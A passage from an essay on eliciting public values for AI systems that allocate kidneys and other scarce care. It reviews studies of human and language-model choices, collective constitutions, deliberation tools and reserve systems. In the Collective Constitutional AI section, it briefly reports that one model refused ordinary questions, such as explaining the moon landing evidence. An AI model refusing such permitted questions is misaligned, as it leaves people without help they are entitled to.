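The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. But when it used them, patients of the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type.

Almost all of this difference fell on hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs were matched about equally often whatever the patient's age or habits. Even a tie-break greatly reduced the chances of an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood, who already had trouble finding a donor.

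The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so the order of the types mattered, not the size of the gaps between their scores. This is reassuring about errors in the scores, but only because the program never weighs one patient against several. If it did, the original scores would put one patient of the top type ahead of four of the second type, while the evenly spaced scores would always favour the larger group.

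### Drawing preferences at random

With a single set of scores, the same types of patient win every tie, even though some participants ranked them differently. In the simulations for Freedman's second paper, the program with fixed scores matched almost every patient of the top type.

Freedman's alternative was to estimate how much the weights people give to age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive the new donor's kidney. Most draws favour young light drinkers, but some favour other patients, so people with less popular profiles occasionally win a tie. The total number of transplants stays about the same.

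Freedman measured success by each recipient's place in the randomly drawn ranking, where 1 is the best of eight. The median was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 when the program ignored patients' characteristics. This test favours random draws, because the program chooses recipients using the same rankings that Freedman then uses to grade it. A better argument for random draws is that people with minority views sometimes get their way instead of never. The drawback is that two identical patients can fare differently because of a draw.

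### The same choice, ten times

Both methods assume that a person who chooses one patient today would choose the same patient next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by giving people 60 kidney choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were the same in every session, except for the order of the patients and their details. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

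When one patient clearly had the stronger claim, people gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On choices that divided the participants, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time. One such choice was between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and one who would gain 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

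Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. In the second study, people took a median of eight seconds over answers that went against their usual choice, and six over the others. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The best predictor was how close the decision was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's other answers to estimate how they would score the two patients, and reversals were more common when the scores were close.

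Fitting a model to these choices is difficult because people are least consistent about the hard ones, which reveal the most about how they trade one criterion against another. Easy choices are stable but reveal little about those trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often pairs of models chose the same patient. These are the averages for the second study:

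| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people | 73% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 89% |

Even the simulated person's models disagreed 11 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. So roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions comes from having too little data. Even so, a model of someone's choices on Monday predicted their choices on Thursday only slightly better than a model of a stranger's choices would.

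Some reversals may be harmless, because a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick either without changing their mind. But the choice still matters to the patients, and a model given only one of the person's answers can't distinguish an arbitrary pick from a firm preference.

### Change or noise?

Those two studies had small samples. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar test in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. On average, people went against their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice, and again did so more often when they found the choice hard. Models were less accurate at predicting the answers of participants whose answers were less stable, and the errors grew over time.

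Some participants came to use fewer criteria as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. A developer has some reason to use the later answers if a participant has thought more about the problem and settled on a simpler principle, but the earlier answers may be better if the participant has just got tired of comparing eight characteristics. The choices alone don't show which has happened. The York discussions of smokers raised the same difficulty, but the researchers there could listen to people's reasons.

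### How people say they decide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues did ask for reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They interviewed 20 Americans from the general public, who each worked through three choices between kidney patients, including two from the earlier study of reversals.

Half of the participants used thresholds or something like them. Some cared whether a patient had any children to look after but not how many. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A weighted sum that adds a fixed number of points for each child and another fixed number for each year of waiting would misrepresent both groups.

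Analysts can fix that problem by recording children as a yes or no. Criteria whose importance depends on other criteria are harder to deal with. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third choice than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways. Another looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close.

A rule like the last one can defeat any scoring system. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the gap is less than five years, in which case the longer wait decides:

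| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20 | 1 |
| Eli | 16 | 4 |
| Farah | 12 | 7 |

Eli beats Dana and Farah beats Eli, because in both cases the gap is only four years and the winner has waited longer. But Dana beats Farah, because that gap is eight years. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, since Farah would have to score higher than Eli, Eli higher than Dana, and Dana higher than Farah. Majority voting can produce this kind of cycle in a group, but here it comes from one person's choices.

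The weighted sum could still be at least as good a guide as the person's own rule, because a waiting list needs an order and a person who saw the cycle might well want to revise the rule. But the model would resolve the conflict without the person ever learning of it.

While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which criteria mattered. One said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but a dataset of choices would record that decision the same way as a confident one.

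Most participants said that giving weights to criteria described their thinking well, but they could say only which weights were larger, not what the weights were. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of a computer doing the "cold math" and sparing people guilt. People would still have to supply the computer's weights, though, and they may have been just as uneasy about doing so.

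### What language models choose

Developers don't usually train general chatbots on people's choices about who gets a kidney, but doctors and patients can still ask a chatbot who should get one. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

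The models mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. When choosing among the eight types of patient from the 2020 survey, several models decided almost entirely by one characteristic. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured younger patients too, but many would choose a healthy 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

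The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of answers from the eight models in that comparison. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third option, people chose it fairly often, but most models almost never did. Replacing the coin toss with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

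Despite this uniformity, the models' priorities were not firm. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku treated drinking as more important than age when their previous answers were in the context, and did the reverse when they were not. Swapping the order in which the two patients were described changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 36 per cent of cases.

### Training on human answers

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means that they continued the models' training on a narrow set of examples. The examples were 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people. The researchers tested the models on ten further choices from each person:

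| Model | Before | After | Before, with coin toss | After, with coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Before training, the language models matched people's choices between two patients little better than chance. After training, the best of them did about as well as a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, which scored 78 per cent on the same data. The language models' wider knowledge therefore seems not to have improved their accuracy on this task.

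The trained models also began to choose the coin toss, but more than 60 per cent of their coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a failure to learn the finer points of human preferences. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given descriptions of the patients but not of the person choosing. If two people answer the same question differently, no single prediction can match both. A fairer test would compare how often the model and people toss a coin on each kind of choice.

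### When models prefer a lottery

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) later found almost the opposite behaviour. They tested 12 newer models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the main scenario, two patients need a kidney, one of whom used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs.

| | Chose the patient without the harmful habit |
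|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random. They held patients as responsible for their habits as people did, but rated it much more unfair to use the habit against them (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with people's 3.9). Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20 per cent of the time, a choice only 3 per cent of people made.

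Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the scenario. Here the patients were otherwise identical and the habit did not affect the medical outlook, so blame was the only reason to prefer one. Calling the random option a coin toss did not change the result. The models were also newer, which may explain part of the difference.

Choosing a coin toss can express indecision or a judgment that neither patient has the better claim. The newer models' written reasoning mostly fits the second meaning, since it typically acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside as unfair to consider. If so, these models were applying a principle of equal treatment more strictly than most people do, rather than expressing the doubt that the interviewed Americans felt.

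*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports broadly similar results. It tested 11 language models on dilemmas about resources for rare diseases, whose possible answers represented different principles of medical ethics. Every model chose justice most often, in 57 to 70 per cent of the comparisons that included it. The models differed more over whether to do good or avoid harm. Equal shares can be a poor rule for rare diseases, where a few patients may be very ill and need much more than others.

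Disagreeing with a survey majority doesn't make the models wrong. After discussion, many of the York participants also stopped wanting to penalise smokers, though the shift did not extend to people who had caused their own illness in general. Training a model to match the 67.6 per cent would bring it closer to people's first answers and perhaps further from the answers they give after discussion.

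### Are these the wrong data?

One objection to this line of research is that lay people making imaginary choices know too little and have nothing at stake. Freedman and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against using their scores in a real kidney exchange, and say that whoever makes the judgements should be able to ask experts about matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. But they point out that medical training doesn't obviously help anyone decide how much a patient's children should count.

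That division between facts and values is sensible, but people's choices mix the two. Some of the interviewed Americans counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected it to damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient. A doctor could correct the medical prediction but has no special authority to overrule the moral judgement, and a fitted weight for drinking combines both. Age has the same problem, since many participants used it as a proxy for years of life gained. If an exchange added a doctor's estimate of those years to a score that already included age, it would count the same consideration twice.

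Another reply to the critics is that every human method has these faults. Committee members can waver too, as one did over the American lung weights, so handing the choice back to a committee would not guarantee consistency. But nobody in these studies put the same questions repeatedly to transplant doctors or patients, who might answer more consistently than people with nothing at stake.

A fixed set of scores has the fault of turning a narrow majority into a uniform rule. In the choice between 20 years of life and a longer wait, 53 per cent of answers favoured the patient who had waited longer. A doctor who wavered as much as the respondents could hesitate or ask a colleague, but a program that ranks patients by fixed scores would choose the patient who had waited longer in every such case.

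## Designing value elicitation for AI allocation systems

Most people who answer elicitation questions never see the ranking their answers produce. Oregon's participants did not learn that their ratings had made coma look milder than acne. Designers of AI allocation systems could show people the ranking before anyone uses it. They could also choose from several other fixes, each suited to a different fault.

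### Showing people the ranking they imply

Suppose Grace chooses between several pairs of kidney patients, and a program finds that her choices fit a simple rule. The rule gives 3 points for each year of life a patient would gain and 2 for each year of waiting. The program then shows her two patients she hasn't compared:

| | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 16 | 2 | 52 |
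| Iris | 12 | 9 | 54 |

If Grace thinks Hugo should come first, she can lower the points for waiting to 1.5, which puts him ahead 51 to 49.5. This could also reorder other pairs, so the program should show her some of them before she settles on the new weight. If every weight she tries produces an order she rejects, she probably doesn't think in weighted sums, and the program needs another kind of rule, such as a threshold.

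The evidence for letting participants revise their answers is indirect. The Rosser/Kind scale, which allowed revision, came closest to the choices people made between patients, but nobody can tell how much the revision helped. Revision also makes interviews longer, and people may "correct" a sound result because it surprises them.

Officials who can edit a ranking can also favour particular people. Oregon's commissioners moved hundreds of entries by hand and did not explain the moves in the published list. A safer arrangement would let participants revise their own answers and let officials change the combined rule, but would not let anyone move a named patient. Officials would publish a reason for each change and apply the change to every similar case.

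A Pennsylvania hospital system used safeguards like these when it held a weighted lottery for 450 doses of a drug that protects people with weak immune systems from Covid-19. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team running the lottery did not know who the patients were. Two team members watched the draw to check that it followed the protocol, and the hospitals allowed no exceptions for lower-risk patients.

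### Reserved shares and fixed limits

Some rankings go wrong because a single order has to express every value. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, planners in Minnesota and New York considered giving health workers priority for ventilators. Both states dropped the idea because, on a single list, health workers might use up every ventilator.

In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) propose a reserve system instead. Officials divide the supply into categories, then set the number of units and the priority order for each. They must also decide which category to fill first, which matters more than it seems.

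Suppose ten patients each need a ventilator and only six are available. The patients are numbered from the best chance of survival to the worst, and patients 2, 5, 7 and 9 are health workers.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | Health workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| All health workers first | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4 |
| Two reserved for health workers, filled first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
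| Two reserved for health workers, filled last | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3 |

Filling the reserve first only guarantees health workers a minimum number of ventilators, which changes nothing here because the two who receive them would have qualified anyway. When officials fill the reserve last, patient 2 has already received an unreserved ventilator, so the reserved ones go to patients 5 and 7, and patient 6 no longer gets one.

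Even experts can misjudge how the order in which categories are filled affects who gets a place. Pathak and colleagues studied systems that start from one common ranking and move a favoured group to the front in each reserved category. If there are at most five categories, including the unreserved one, and nobody belongs to two favoured groups, swapping a group's category with the one after it never reduces the group's number of places. With six categories, they found an example in which the same swap reduced a group's places from three to two.

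By May 2021 more than a dozen American states and other jurisdictions had used reserves to allocate Covid vaccines. Massachusetts reserved 20 per cent for hard-hit areas, while Tennessee planned to reserve 10 per cent and then cut it to 5. Officials can use the theory to predict what a reserve of a given size will do, but not to decide what size is fair.

Pathak and colleagues also count Oregon among their successes because a state committee on emergency care described reserves favourably in a 2023 consultation paper. But that committee finished its work without reaching consensus on any recommendations, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Crisis Care Guidance*.

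The Pennsylvania draw used a weighted lottery, which raises some people's chances instead of setting a share aside for them. It included 10,834 patients and gave those from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods two entries each. This group made up 16.6 per cent of the patients and received 29.1 per cent of the offers. Black patients received 9.1 per cent of offers, compared with about 7.1 per cent in simulated draws without the extra entries.

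But only 125 of the 450 people received the drug. Many declined it or did not answer the phone. Three of the 41 Black patients offered the drug received it, compared with 118 of 402 White patients. Black patients therefore made up 2.4 per cent of those treated, about a third of their share of the draw. This happened even though McCreary and colleagues had arranged free transport, plain-language calls and 22 treatment centres, so a designer can't assume that a fair order will lead to fair treatment.

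A fixed limit, by contrast, forbids the system to use a consideration at all. In March 2020 Alabama's plan called people with severe or profound mental disabilities "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". The state withdrew the plan that April after a backlash. A ban on using disability in this way would have ruled out that line regardless of the score. But a limit still applies when it does a lot of harm to other patients, which is a good reason to have few limits.

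### Principles from the public

Pairwise comparisons record what people chose but not why, so a model can learn a habit that nobody would defend as a principle. Developers can instead ask people for their principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

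The researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 50% | 77% | 0.45 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

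A wins a simple vote count, but B scores higher because neither group dislikes it much. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this, but it protects only the groups that the researchers' method detects. A small minority spread across both groups can still lose every vote.

The researchers kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles, or constitution. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. It also answered some questions that the other model refused, explaining for example why scientists accept that the moon landing was real.

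This is good evidence that public principles can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model followed them, because Huang and colleagues did not test that directly. In February 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

The process also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. The thirteen values from Oregon's meetings also came without a way to resolve conflicts between them. An allocation system faces such conflicts constantly, so its designers would have to ask about trade-offs as well as principles.

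OpenAI instead worked from examples in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

People agreed with this second ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the rules, then adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others.

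The 80 per cent figure partly reflects the model that applied the rules, which had already learned from human preferences and might have interpreted vague rules in ways people like. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. Asking would have been an easy way to let them revise the result.

### A machine that drafts agreements

In both of these exercises people gave their views separately. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine comes closer to deliberation, although its participants still don't talk to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,700 people in Britain, usually in groups of five:

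1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements for the group. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election selects the best.
3. Members rank the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine drafts new versions, and members rank those.

The voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. In one experiment, members preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained participants with a cash incentive, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an expert.

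The process also brought people's views closer together. Within a group, the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. It did not grow among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

Between 64 and 68 per cent of participants preferred the statements revised after criticism, and a further experiment suggested that the work they had put in was not the only reason. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.36 in the revised statements, although minorities made up 29 per cent of groups on average. This is the best evidence here for letting people see a result and correct it, though participants were correcting a paragraph, not a ranking.

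*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, which need not aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already suggested that people may endorse a statement because they believe it came from a fair process, not because they agree with all of it.

Vagueness is the more practical worry for allocation. Most people would probably endorse "priority should reflect both need and benefit", but Britain's liver score already fits that description and still disadvantages many younger patients. The machine also does not check facts, and the trial's citizens' assembly of 200 people had no expert witnesses. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that participants must still read, write and come back, so their attention limits how many questions they can settle.

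### Deferring when people are divided

A designer can set a minimum level of agreement and stop the system from deciding cases that fall below it, so that a fixed score doesn't turn a narrow majority's preference into a rule for every case.

The 2020 kidney survey shows how an allocation program might defer when the public is divided. The survey compared eight types of patient, which makes 28 pairs. If the program decided only when the model predicted that at least 65 per cent of people would agree, it would decide 26 pairs and defer on two. Both of those pairs compare a 30-year-old who drank heavily with a 70-year-old who drank little, when the two are otherwise equally healthy. Deferring on them would show officials which choices the public had not settled.

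The choice of 65 per cent is itself a value judgement. A badly fitting model can also give a wrong picture of how divided people are, so designers should check the actual votes as well. The rule doesn't account for how much people care, so it would not have deferred in the Pell Grant example.

Referring cases that divide the public to a doctor makes sense if people disagreed because they lacked medical facts. If they disagreed about blame or age, a doctor has no better answer and may not want to decide. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists seemed to prefer leaving social considerations to policymakers. A lottery is often better for those cases because it doesn't require declaring either side right. It is also quick, which matters when a donated organ must be used before a committee could decide.

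The partial coverage that Sandman allows near the funding line similarly reduces the harm from a misplaced treatment, but some patients still lose out by bad luck.

There is little evidence that having an AI system pass difficult cases to people would improve allocation. Most of the 20 Americans in the kidney interviews wanted substantial human oversight, but the interviews didn't test whether oversight led to better decisions. People's choices are also least stable in difficult cases.

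### Reasons, appeals and revision

No method of asking people about their values will catch every error before a system is in use. Officials discovered the blood-group fault in the American lung score only by watching who received transplants. They can find such errors early by publishing the rules, hearing appeals and revising the rules on a schedule.

Published rules help only if they are precise. In April 2020 Massachusetts published an exact points table for allocating ventilators, then added that workers vital to the public health response should get "heightened priority", without saying how much. Arizona listed several possible tie-breakers but didn't say how to choose between them. A reserve system is easier to check if officials publish the priority of the last person admitted in each category, because patients can compare it with their own.

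Appeals help the patients who make them and can also alert officials to a fault in the rule. Requests for higher lung scores rose sharply while the blood-group fault lasted. Because patients with persistent doctors are likely to appeal more often, officials should treat a run of similar appeals as a reason to examine the rule for everyone.

Oregon revised its emergency guidance after public comment and published a summary of the comments and changes. It also promised further updates, though the promise would be stronger with a date. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary Oregon Crisis Care Guidance*, several people asked for someone with expertise in disability on the teams that would choose between patients.

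AI developers have begun to do some of this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document that people can criticise and that has changed substantially since 2024. But chatbot users rarely know what other reply the model might have given, so they have little reason to appeal. Revision can also reopen a compromise that people had accepted.

### A learned score that allocates livers

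Freedman and colleagues tested their kidney scores only in simulations. Britain's liver score has ranked real patients since 2018, and the policy in force since October 2025 still uses it for most adults. It is an AI system only in the broad sense that its designers fitted it to past cases.

Its weights did not come from public choices. Statisticians estimated them from patients' records, and the designers chose the five-year limit.

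The model contains no record of anyone's opinion, so deferring when people disagree wouldn't help here. Asking the public to compare pairs of patients would help. Without changing the survival model, the scheme could then protect younger adults by reserving a share of livers for them, as it already does for patients with unusual liver diseases.

### How far the comparison with health rationing holds

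Oregon's eleven commissioners could read all 709 lines of their list. The list implied about 251,000 pairwise comparisons, but an absurd entry stood out beside its neighbours. An AI system that considers just 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient can distinguish more than a million types of patient, which form about 550 billion pairs. A general chatbot also answers questions that nobody listed in advance, and the wording of a question can change its answer.

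The usual reply is that officials don't need to read every decision, because they can inspect a random sample or simulate the results, as the lung committee did. If reviewers spend a few weeks checking 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no bad ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand is bad.

An error limit of 0.1 per cent still allows up to 1,000 bad decisions in every million, and they may all affect the same small group. A random sample of 100 lines from Oregon's list would have had only a 14 per cent chance of including any particular line. Reviewers should therefore also deliberately check rare conditions, disabilities, and cases where two principles conflict. Even then, they will find it difficult to recognise a mistake if they share the assumption behind it.

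Oregon and OpenAI also had different kinds of authority. Oregon's legislature created the commission by law, and federal officials could refuse its plan. OpenAI chose the examples, decided which public proposals to accept, and said it was less likely to change its highest-level rules. It acknowledged that the process might not be legitimate enough because so much of it was automated. A company can learn what 1,000 people want by surveying them, but the survey doesn't give it the authority to decide for everyone else.

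Chatbot developers also have no fixed budget to divide between users' requests. Answering one user doesn't usually prevent them from answering another, so they can often give different users different answers and may not need a single ranking. But without a budget, people are less likely to notice what others lose by a choice. OpenAI's participants judged replies in isolation, for example considering erotica without weighing children's safety. Oregon's telephone survey had a similar weakness.

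The comparison is much closer for an AI system that a hospital or public agency uses to allocate organs, drugs or beds. The supply is limited, the agency has legal authority, and each patient who moves up pushes another down. Simulation is also more useful, because the system has a defined waiting list and measurable results. But a simulation can reproduce the designers' mistakes, as the lung simulations did for blood group O.
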